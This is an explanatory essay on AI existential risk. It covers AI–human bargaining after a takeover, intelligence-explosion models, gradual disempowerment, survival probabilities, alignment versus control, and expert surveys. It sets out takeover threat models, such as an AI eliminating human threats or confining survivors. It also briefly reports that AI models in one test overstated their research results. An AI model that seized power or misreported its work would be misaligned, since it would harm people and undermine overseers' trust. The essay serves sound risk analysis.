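If an AI had a 70% chance of winning a fight against people, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 10% of what was at stake, it should let them keep up to 40% rather than fight. If its chance of winning were 99.9% and its losses 0.1%, it should let them keep at most 0.2%. Even 0.2% would be far more than people needed to stay alive, so a very weak bargaining position could save them. But the AI might prefer to remove the threat from people who could still do damage.

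Goldstein argues that bargains to avoid war between people and an AI would often fail. The two sides might disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure. An AI whose power was growing quickly couldn't credibly promise to keep a deal that it would soon be strong enough to break. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by sparing each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither, so the two sides would lack an obvious limit to agree on. Goldstein applies the model only to AIs about as powerful as humanity, because it doesn't cover conflicts in which one side is vastly stronger. After a complete takeover, the AI would be certain to win any fight and would lose almost nothing by fighting, so people would have nothing left to bargain with.

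Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. At present, a company can legally shut down or retrain any AI whose goals it dislikes, so a misaligned AI has little to lose by attacking first. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing, while if both attack, each gets 1,000. So attacking is better whatever the other side does. A contract to leave each other alone wouldn't help, since after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a suit. But courts could enforce small trades. If each side gains 3 from every trade, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

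The result depends heavily on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But if each side discounted each successive trade by more than about 0.06%, even an endless series of trades would be worth less than 5,000. Discounting might not matter if the two sides traded thousands of times a day. The model also treats victory as a single prize, but an AI that won could keep using everything it had taken.

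People must also have something to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better than humans at every job. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than a human could, but repairs would take time away from finding primes, so it might hire a person to do them in exchange for a vaccine formula.

Yudkowsky objects that this reasoning, which economists call comparative advantage, assumes both sides go on existing. If a person's work is worth $50 to the AI, but the AI could make $77 from the sunlight and land that keep the person alive, it would do better to take the sunlight and land, much as many owners stopped feeding their horses once they had cars. Salib and Goldstein admit that AIs could copy themselves instead of hiring anyone, and that these rights would provide no safety if people had nothing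 to offer.

Legal rights might therefore make a takeover less likely while people and AIs still needed each other. They would do little for people afterwards, because courts can protect the weak only if someone powerful enforces their rulings.

### What kind of life it might be

An AI with a weaker motive to keep people alive would probably give them a worse life. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would take more of the AI's resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and that storing them as computer copies would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of its resources. So an AI that cared just enough to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a sealed habitat.

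Matolcsi wants to bargain for a much better life. The AI would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and interfere only to stop them from wiping themselves out, for example by building another dangerous AI. People could raise children, argue about politics and try to improve the world. For most of them, daily life might be no worse than it is now. But they could not reach the stars without the AI's permission, and they could never remove it from power.

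Cappelen and colleagues would probably count Matolcsi's version as survival, but not the habitat if people there could not make meaningful choices. In the ordinary sense of the word, humanity would survive in both.

Either life would last only as long as the AI's reason for allowing it. Greenblatt's estimate covers the first 300 years after a takeover. After that, if there were a 2% chance each century that the AI changed its mind or built a successor that didn't share its scruples, people would have about a 55% chance of lasting another 3,000 years. This is why Matolcsi wants the AI to bind itself permanently at the start, before it becomes smart enough to work out that nobody is watching.

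## How soon after its arrival humanity could be lost

People who say that humanity would not long survive a superintelligence can mean very different timescales. An AI might seize power within months, or people might hand over their influence gradually over decades. Humanity might also get through the early years safely and then fall to a later generation of AI, because a small risk each year adds up. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found both sudden and gradual versions among experts who expect extinction or permanent disempowerment. Some describe a single AI that cooperates until it suddenly takes over, and others describe AIs replacing people in one economic or political role after another.

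### How AI research could feed on itself

The case for a sudden loss usually starts from Good's intelligence explosion. If AIs did all the work of improving AI software, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which would improve the software again. This loop could run much faster than one that depends on new chips, because nobody would have to build a factory between improvements.

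*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers. That computing power can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI generates about 500,000 tokens while doing a day of a human researcher's work. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AIs would need no more computing power than today's AIs. Even two million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that AI companies employ now.

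But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Let $r$ be the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AIs do all the research, the balance works out as follows:

1. To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply the total amount of research by $2^{1/r}$.
2. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before.
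3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who work through a given amount of research in half the time.
4. So each doubling takes $2^{1/r}/2 = 2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before.

Growth accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling took that long, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient, would take very different times:

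| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 15 months |
| 1.25 | 87% | 26 months |
| 1 | The same | 45 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 384 years |

With $r = 2$, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into less than 16 months. This is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before then. It could still be roughly right for the first ten doublings, which might be enough to leave people far behind.

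### What researchers know about r

Published estimates of $r$ are mostly above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses an estimate of about 1.25, which Erdil and colleagues found for software in fields such as computer vision and chess. Chan and colleagues report newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. But the uncertainty is large. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, and one of these intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

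Averaging these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster after about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. They assume that doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which seems generous, because people in larger teams usually duplicate some of one another's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, reaching the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years with the same $r$. That is still very fast, so this assumption matters much less than whether $r$ is above 1.

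Estimates of $r$ from historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so researchers may be crediting better software with gains that came from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Researchers also mostly leave out improvements to models after pretraining, which would make the estimates too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, concludes that explosive growth in software is plausible and worth preparing for, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

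### Experiments, people and waiting

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, so adding more of them may not speed up progress much unless they find ways to advance without experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, makes this point mathematically. If extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion unless it could also have done so with a fixed number of human researchers. That looks unlikely, because many fields have needed a growing number of human researchers just to sustain progress.

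Nobody knows how well small experiments can substitute for large ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion would not happen if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. However, researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and millions of AIs doing research might get better at this.

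The tasks that AI can't do could also hold up the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research that still needs people for some tasks. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with those tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both that efficiency grows fast enough and that the share of work needing a human shrinks fast enough, and whichever lags limits the overall pace.

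Even with unlimited computing power, each cycle of the loop takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on, until their speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months. Growth still speeds up at first, then settles at one doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year.

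Ord thinks some such minimum is very likely. Chan and colleagues point out that training runs alone can take three months or more, although developers might shorten them or keep improving the same model without retraining it. Ord finds it most plausible that growth will accelerate as AIs take over the research, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because the training data lack information about some skills.

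A minimum cycle time would only keep an explosion from being infinitely fast, and sixteenfold growth a year would still be worrying. Limits on computing power and tasks that remain unautomated could prevent an explosion altogether. Ord also warns that if each new model is a much bigger leap than the last, society loses the chance to learn from models that are only moderately dangerous.

### Evidence from 2026

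The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

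The estimate is shaky. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. And if AI only doubled the pace of progress once, ten years of progress would take five, which is much slower than an explosion. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation aren't yet large enough for an explosion to sustain itself, though they expect newer systems to be getting close. Anthropic has said that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

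People might also pass an important threshold without noticing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

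The faster progress may have a more ordinary explanation than self-improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then benefited all at once from the ordinary human research and spare computing power that had built up in that time. If so, progress should slow down again once OpenAI has used up those gains, and the next few models will help to show which explanation is right.

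Loss also misses a large part of what makes models capable because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Other measures also differ on the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time models began to reason before answering, but that one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

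AI did badly in a more direct test of whether it can invent new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to match a recent human method that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the poor results fit better with difficulty learning from slow, noisy experiments than with an inability to have new ideas. A software explosion would need research that relies on such experiments.

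Ege Erdil expects a slower course, though he helped produce the estimate of $r$ at 1.25. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Someone can therefore think that $r$ is probably above 1 and still doubt that an explosion is close, although a 20% chance within about two years is still substantial.

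Surveys of researchers have shown a similar spread. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 how likely superintelligence was to follow once AI could do most jobs as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Rendall and colleagues cite a larger survey from 2023, in which more than half the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. These answers are guesses about something nobody has seen, and the older ones come from a time when AI was far weaker.

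### From an explosion to extinction

A fast explosion would shorten the time between superintelligence arriving and being able to take power. It would also give attackers an advantage in some fields. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, by contrast, AI could find holes and fix them at similar speeds.

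But even after an explosion in software, an AI would still need people at first to keep its machines running. If it took control of governments and armies six months after its arrival, but needed another ten years to build machines that could maintain themselves, people might survive for those ten years after losing power.

For this reason, people losing control within months is more plausible than people going extinct within months. Extinction that soon would be more plausible if companies had deployed large numbers of capable robots worldwide before superintelligence arrived, or if the AI didn't care about its own survival. A delay before extinction would help people only if they could use it to regain control, or if the AI came to have a reason to spare them.

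### Losing influence slowly

Amadori and colleagues' gradual version needs neither an explosion nor an AI that plots against anyone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without them. The process could go as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at one kind of work after another.
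2. Organisations that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant ones follow.
3. Governments no longer need people as taxpayers, officials or soldiers, and companies no longer need them as workers. Both have less reason to give people what they want.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Whoever controls the economy can influence politics and culture, and politics and culture in turn decide who controls the economy.
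5. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they no longer have the means to do it.

Governments funded by oil revenue are a partial comparison. They can ignore their citizens more easily than governments that depend on taxes, and many do. But institutions that were strong before the oil money arrived can survive it, and some oil-rich countries are democracies that treat their people very well. So a government that doesn't need its citizens' money won't necessarily neglect them.

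Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against equating delegation with disempowerment. People who hand over decisions may keep the right to overrule the AI, the ability to replace it, and institutions that can change the whole arrangement. An argument that the loss would be permanent has to explain why each of these would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues' best explanation is probably competition. A country might be legally free to take its economy back from AI but unable to afford it while its rivals kept relying on AI.

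Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the paper, doubted that people would lose influence in this way if developers had learned to make each AI do what its owner intended at little extra cost. People could ask their AIs where the process was leading and have the AIs defend their interests, much as a rich person who knows nothing about finance can hire an honest adviser. This reply is strong for people who own companies or control governments, but weaker for everyone else, who might have no property to defend and no powerful AI to defend it. It also does less to solve a race, because each honest adviser might tell its client that slowing down alone would be ruinous. But honest advisers would make it easier to negotiate an agreement to slow down together.

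Superintelligence could already do nearly all mental work when it arrived, so organisations would have a much stronger reason to adopt it quickly than they have to adopt new technology now. People might therefore have less time to notice the problem than the decades that slow adoption would allow.

Even complete disempowerment would lead to extinction only if people everywhere lost something they needed to live and nobody with power chose to provide it. Suppose AI made the economy a thousand times larger while people's share of income fell from nearly all of it to 1%. They would have about ten times as much money as before. But if AI-run companies bid up the price of land and energy a thousandfold, that money would buy only a hundredth as much of either. Without laws that protected farmland or guaranteed people food, most people could starve.

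Some people would probably survive even this. A few thousand on a protected reserve might keep the species going, so extinction would require the expansion to take over every reserve or make the whole planet unlivable. An AI-dominated culture might also lead people to have fewer children. But even if the population halved every generation, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to die out, and they wouldn't die out at all if one community kept having enough children. People could plausibly lose their influence within decades by the slow route, but extinction would require these further steps and would probably take much longer.

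### Surviving one year after another

Suppose people keep both their lives and their influence through the first years. Their chance of surviving for $n$ years is then the product of their chances of surviving each one:

$$S(n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n),$$

where $h_t$ is the hazard rate in year $t$. If it stays at 1%, the chance of surviving a century is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it starts at 5% but falls by a fifth each year, the chance levels off at about 78% and stays there however long people wait.

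A good approximation explains why. Long-run survival is roughly $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the sum of all the yearly hazards. When the hazard starts at 5% and falls by a fifth each year, the sum is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and $e^{-0.25}$ is about 78%. The sum depends heavily on how quickly the hazard falls and on whether it ever stops falling:

| Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 3,000 years |
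|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | Almost zero |
| Starts at 5%, falls by 2% of its value each year | 11% | 8% |
| Starts at 5%, falls by a fifth each year, but never below 0.1% | 72% | 4% |
| Starts at 5%, falls by a fifth each year without limit | 78% | 78% |

The last two rows are nearly the same over a century but very different over three thousand years. The dangerous beginning matters most over the next hundred years, while a small risk that never goes away matters much more over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind.

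The hazard could fall over time partly because survival is evidence of safety. Suppose we think it equally likely that superintelligence carries no risk and that it carries a 2% risk every year. The hazard in the first year is then 1%. If people survive a century, the chance that the risk is 2% a year drops from 50% to about 12%, and the hazard drops to about 0.2%. Their chance of surviving that century is 57%, compared with 37% if the hazard were known to be 1% throughout. But this reasoning fails if the AI is waiting until it no longer needs people, because a peaceful century would then be very weak evidence about its intentions.

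If most of the risk comes from each new generation of AI, the danger itself shrinks only when new generations become safer or stop coming. Twenty generations with a 1% risk each leave an 82% chance of survival, whether they arrive over twenty years or over two. An intelligence explosion would fit them into the shorter period, so researchers would have less time to use what they learned from one generation to make the next one safer. But if progress then levelled off, as Ord expects, fewer new systems would add risk afterwards.

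People could also agree to ban further AI development before progress stopped on its own. Cappelen and colleagues point out that such a ban would have to remain stable for thousands of years, and that if it allowed existing systems but forbade stronger ones, the line between the two would be unclear. Governments have some advantage in enforcing a ban now, because the most powerful AIs need special chips that are scarce and very hard to make. A superintelligence might find ways to do the same work with ordinary chips, and a ban that relied on scarcity would then stop working.

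An aligned superintelligence might do more than any treaty to lower the risk. It could help researchers check its successors, find dangerous projects and fix weaknesses in oversight that would otherwise recur with each new generation of AI. But to stop every dangerous project, it would need to watch and overrule almost everyone. People would then be relying on one system to keep its good values for thousands of years, and they might be unable to replace it if those values slowly changed.

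## How likely survival is when the steps are combined

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of the steps into a single number. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power away from people by 2070. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

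| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build, at an affordable price, AIs that plan, understand their situation and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
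| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes in the individual probabilities can produce a shift that large. If each of the first five were ten points higher, the product would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the fourth premise's probability is 65% or 75%, so "about 5%" is a rough figure even for a reader who accepts all six premises.

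Nearly half of the probability Carlsmith gave to avoiding catastrophe came from the chance that nobody would build such AIs by 2070. If somebody does, his last four premises put the chance of catastrophe at 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. By catastrophe he means that humanity permanently loses power, which may not lead to extinction. If one takeover in four led to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the chance of extinction would be about 2.5%.

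### Four layers of protection

Carlsmith lists things that all have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, whereas Cappelen and colleagues list four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive. The layers are technical limits, a ban, alignment and oversight. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, with humanity surviving as soon as one lands heads. They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

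They try out the probabilities that several imaginary people might assign, rather than settling on one set. The last column below drops the first two layers, since neither can help once an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity exists.

| Imaginary person | Technical limits | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | The same, once such an AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
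| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer and by a factor of 6,561 on the result. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer somewhere between 5% and 25%. The chance of destruction then lies between 32% and 81%. (They print 24% as the lower figure, but that would require layers that work 30% of the time.)

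Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to get the risk below 5%. Suppose the first two layers together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk to 5%, a person then has to be at least 75% confident that either alignment or oversight will work. They call this quite a strong attitude, but it isn't very strong, because two layers that each have a 50% chance of working together provide 75%.

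Being 95% confident of survival is much harder once a superintelligence exists, because the layers that gave the moderate optimist most of their confidence are gone. The person then has to be 95% confident that at least one of the two remaining layers will hold, which means giving each about a 78% chance.

Alignment is also broader in this model than in Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues count any AI as aligned if its goals keep it from destroying humanity, including one that happens to spare people though nobody managed to align it. A reader who gives alignment in this sense a 50% chance may therefore think the chance of deliberately aligning AI is lower.

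### When the layers fail together

The 6.25% figure is easy to misuse. Suppose there are two kinds of world. In an easy world, each of the four layers works 80% of the time, and in a hard world, each works 20% of the time. Nobody knows which kind we live in, and each is equally likely. Every layer then has a 50% chance of working, just as the moderate optimist thought. But the chance that all four fail is

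$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^4) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4096 + 0.0016) \approx 21\%,$$

which is more than three times as high.

Each failure is evidence that the world is hard, which makes the next layer less likely to work. The first layer has a 50% chance of working. If it fails, the chance that the world is hard rises to 80%, and the second layer has only a 32% chance of working. The next layer's chance falls to 24% after two failures and 21% after three.

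This shows how far wrong someone could go by using each layer's general success rate in the four-layer model. It doesn't refute the model itself, which uses the chance that each layer works *given* that the others have failed.

Several dangers could make all the steps to survival hard at once, including a fast intelligence explosion, rivalry between countries, and AIs skilled at deception.

An early failure can also lead people to strengthen later safeguards. Suppose alignment fails half the time, and that in half of those cases an earlier, weaker AI misbehaves so openly that people tighten their controls. If the tightened controls work 90% of the time and the ordinary ones 30%, the chance of loss is 20%, compared with 35% if there were never a warning. The incidents of 2026 were warnings of roughly this kind, so how companies and governments respond to them matters a lot.

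When only alignment and control are left, dependence between them has a smaller effect. In the two-world example, it raises the chance that both fail from 25% to 34%.

### Whether long chains mislead

Estimates like Carlsmith's draw two opposite criticisms. One, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, is that people tend to give moderate probabilities to steps they can't picture clearly, so splitting the same danger into more steps makes it look less likely. Someone who gives every step 50% will get 25% for an argument with two steps and 1.6% for one with six.

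Multiplying the chances of many steps can also make survival look less likely than it is. For example, one could say that humanity will survive only if people align the leading company's AI, align its rivals' AIs, prevent theft, keep every successor safe and stop anyone from removing the safeguards. If each step has an 80% chance of success, multiplying them gives humanity only a 33% chance of survival. But this calculation treats the steps as independent, when success at one makes the others much easier.

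For *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones 5.47. The difference doesn't show who is right, because extra premises may be separate reasons for the same conclusion. But when every premise has to be true, a longer argument should make its author less confident.

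A partial remedy is to estimate the end result directly as well. If somebody's six steps multiply to 5% but they would refuse a bet at those odds, either one of the steps or their gut feeling is wrong, and comparing the two can help them find the mistake. Carlsmith's revision shows that a careful person's estimate can change by a factor of two within about a year.

The other complaint is that multiplying guesses makes the result look more precise than it is. A figure like 6.25% may be only four 50% guesses multiplied together. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, tries to account for this by giving each step a range of possible values, some spanning several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty is this large.

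That last step doesn't work if the question is whether people will survive. In the two-world example, the risk is equally likely to be 0.16% or 41%, so humanity still has a 21% chance of being lost, the average of the two. But Bates's way of presenting the risk is still useful, because it suggests that finding out which kind of world we live in would be far more useful than estimating the average more precisely.

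### How far alignment and control move the answer

The three-factor formula shows how much depends on each safeguard. Suppose a superintelligence has a 90% chance of being able to take power. The table gives the chance that it takes power under different assumptions about alignment and control.

| Chance that it would try | People fail to stop it 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
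|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 23% | 41% |
| 98% | 9% | 44% | 79% |

The evidence from training makes it hard to defend a figure below 1% or as high as 98% for the chance that it would try. Excluding those figures still leaves almost the whole range in the table, from less than one in a thousand to nearly four in five.

Alignment affects the chance of survival more than control does. Going down any column of the table multiplies the risk by 98, while going across any row multiplies it by nine. The difference is partly due to the values chosen for the table, which include training producing a trustworthy AI 99 times out of 100, but not people stopping 99 out of 100 hostile superintelligences. The first isn't absurd, but it is hard to think of a reason to believe the second.

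The benefit of better controls depends heavily on how likely a superintelligence is to try to take over. If it would almost certainly try, cutting the failure rate of control from 90% to 50% would lower the risk by 35 percentage points. If it had only a 1% chance of trying, the same improvement would lower the risk by less than half a percentage point. So people who expect alignment to fail have the most reason to work on control, although many of them expect control to fail too.

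They may be right to connect the two. If the same facts about AI make both safeguards weak or both strong, the truth is more likely to lie near the top left or bottom right of the table than near the other two corners. Someone who thought the top left and bottom right equally likely, and ruled out everything else, would put the chance of a takeover at about 40%.

People might survive a takeover. In the cell where alignment and control each fail half the time, the chance of takeover is 23%. Greenblatt puts the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction at one in four, which makes the overall chance of extinction about 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that it would, which makes the overall chance about 22%. Disagreement about what an AI would do after a takeover can therefore change the chance of extinction as much as a large disagreement about control.

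### What surveys and forecasts have found

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question was about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 of them answered it. Half said 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

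The question has no time limit, mixes extinction with disempowerment and doesn't assume that anyone builds a superintelligence. Another question in the same survey comes closer, because it assumes that AI comes to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of respondents to that question gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. So a journalist could truthfully report that researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%, or that more than a third of them put it at 10% or higher.

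About 20,000 people received an invitation, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. If others stayed away for the same reason, the results are too high. The organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance, but within each group the people who responded may still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

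The wording of a survey question greatly affects the answers. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The centre concluded that it was not existential risk. This is compatible with the other survey. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction one day, and a near-certainty of mass disinformation this year, might well name disinformation. Open questions are a good way to learn what people think about unprompted, but a poor measure of how likely they think it is.

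The participants' other forecasts give some reason for caution. In 2022, respondents to a similar survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. If a group's forecast can move by 13 years between surveys a year apart, its views on what happens afterwards probably aren't very stable either.

#### Forecasting tournaments and panels

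In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including AI experts, specialists in existential risk and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), to estimate the risk from various threats to humanity. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists in existential risk gave the highest median estimate, 4.75%, and estimates within nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. The superforecasters' median was roughly a tenth of the domain experts'.

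It is unclear which of these groups deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where the past is usually a good guide. Specialists know the arguments better, but many of them chose the field because they already thought the danger was large. All of these figures also predate almost all of AI's current abilities.

The institute's newer project repeatedly surveys a panel of experts on questions including how fast AI will improve. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and turns years of research into days or weeks. The average expert gave 28% to a slow scenario in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything, though that scenario already looks out of date, at least in mathematics. One reader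 of the full report thought it quite likely that the institute had misreported the experts' answers. Even if the figures are right, they concern the arrival of powerful AI, not whether people would survive it.

AI researchers have since become more worried, or at least more willing to act on their worries. More than half of those questioned in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. But we can't infer from this policy preference how high they think the risk is, since someone who puts it at 3% could reasonably want to slow down, while someone who puts it at 30% might oppose a slowdown that only careful companies would obey.

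#### The public, and the models themselves

The American public sounds more pessimistic than the researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 53% of whom thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. "Somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 60% to another, so these answers can't be converted into a probability. But 63% thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control. At least one respondent in ten therefore thought loss of control likely but didn't say the same about destruction, a distinction that most of the public debate leaves out.

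In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' had, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of their answers about the most likely cause. The figures rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

This shouldn't be counted as 241 more experts, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the survey itself, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that AI may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. That could become a practical problem if people who are unsure what to think ask a chatbot first.

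### Individual estimates

Personal estimates cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Those below come from the writing of the people who made them or from reports by Axios, Klainerman, Scher and colleagues, and The Jerusalem Post (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

| Person | Estimate | Of what | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
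| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Irving, an AI researcher | About 50% | The kind of disaster Coxon warned of | None | None stated |
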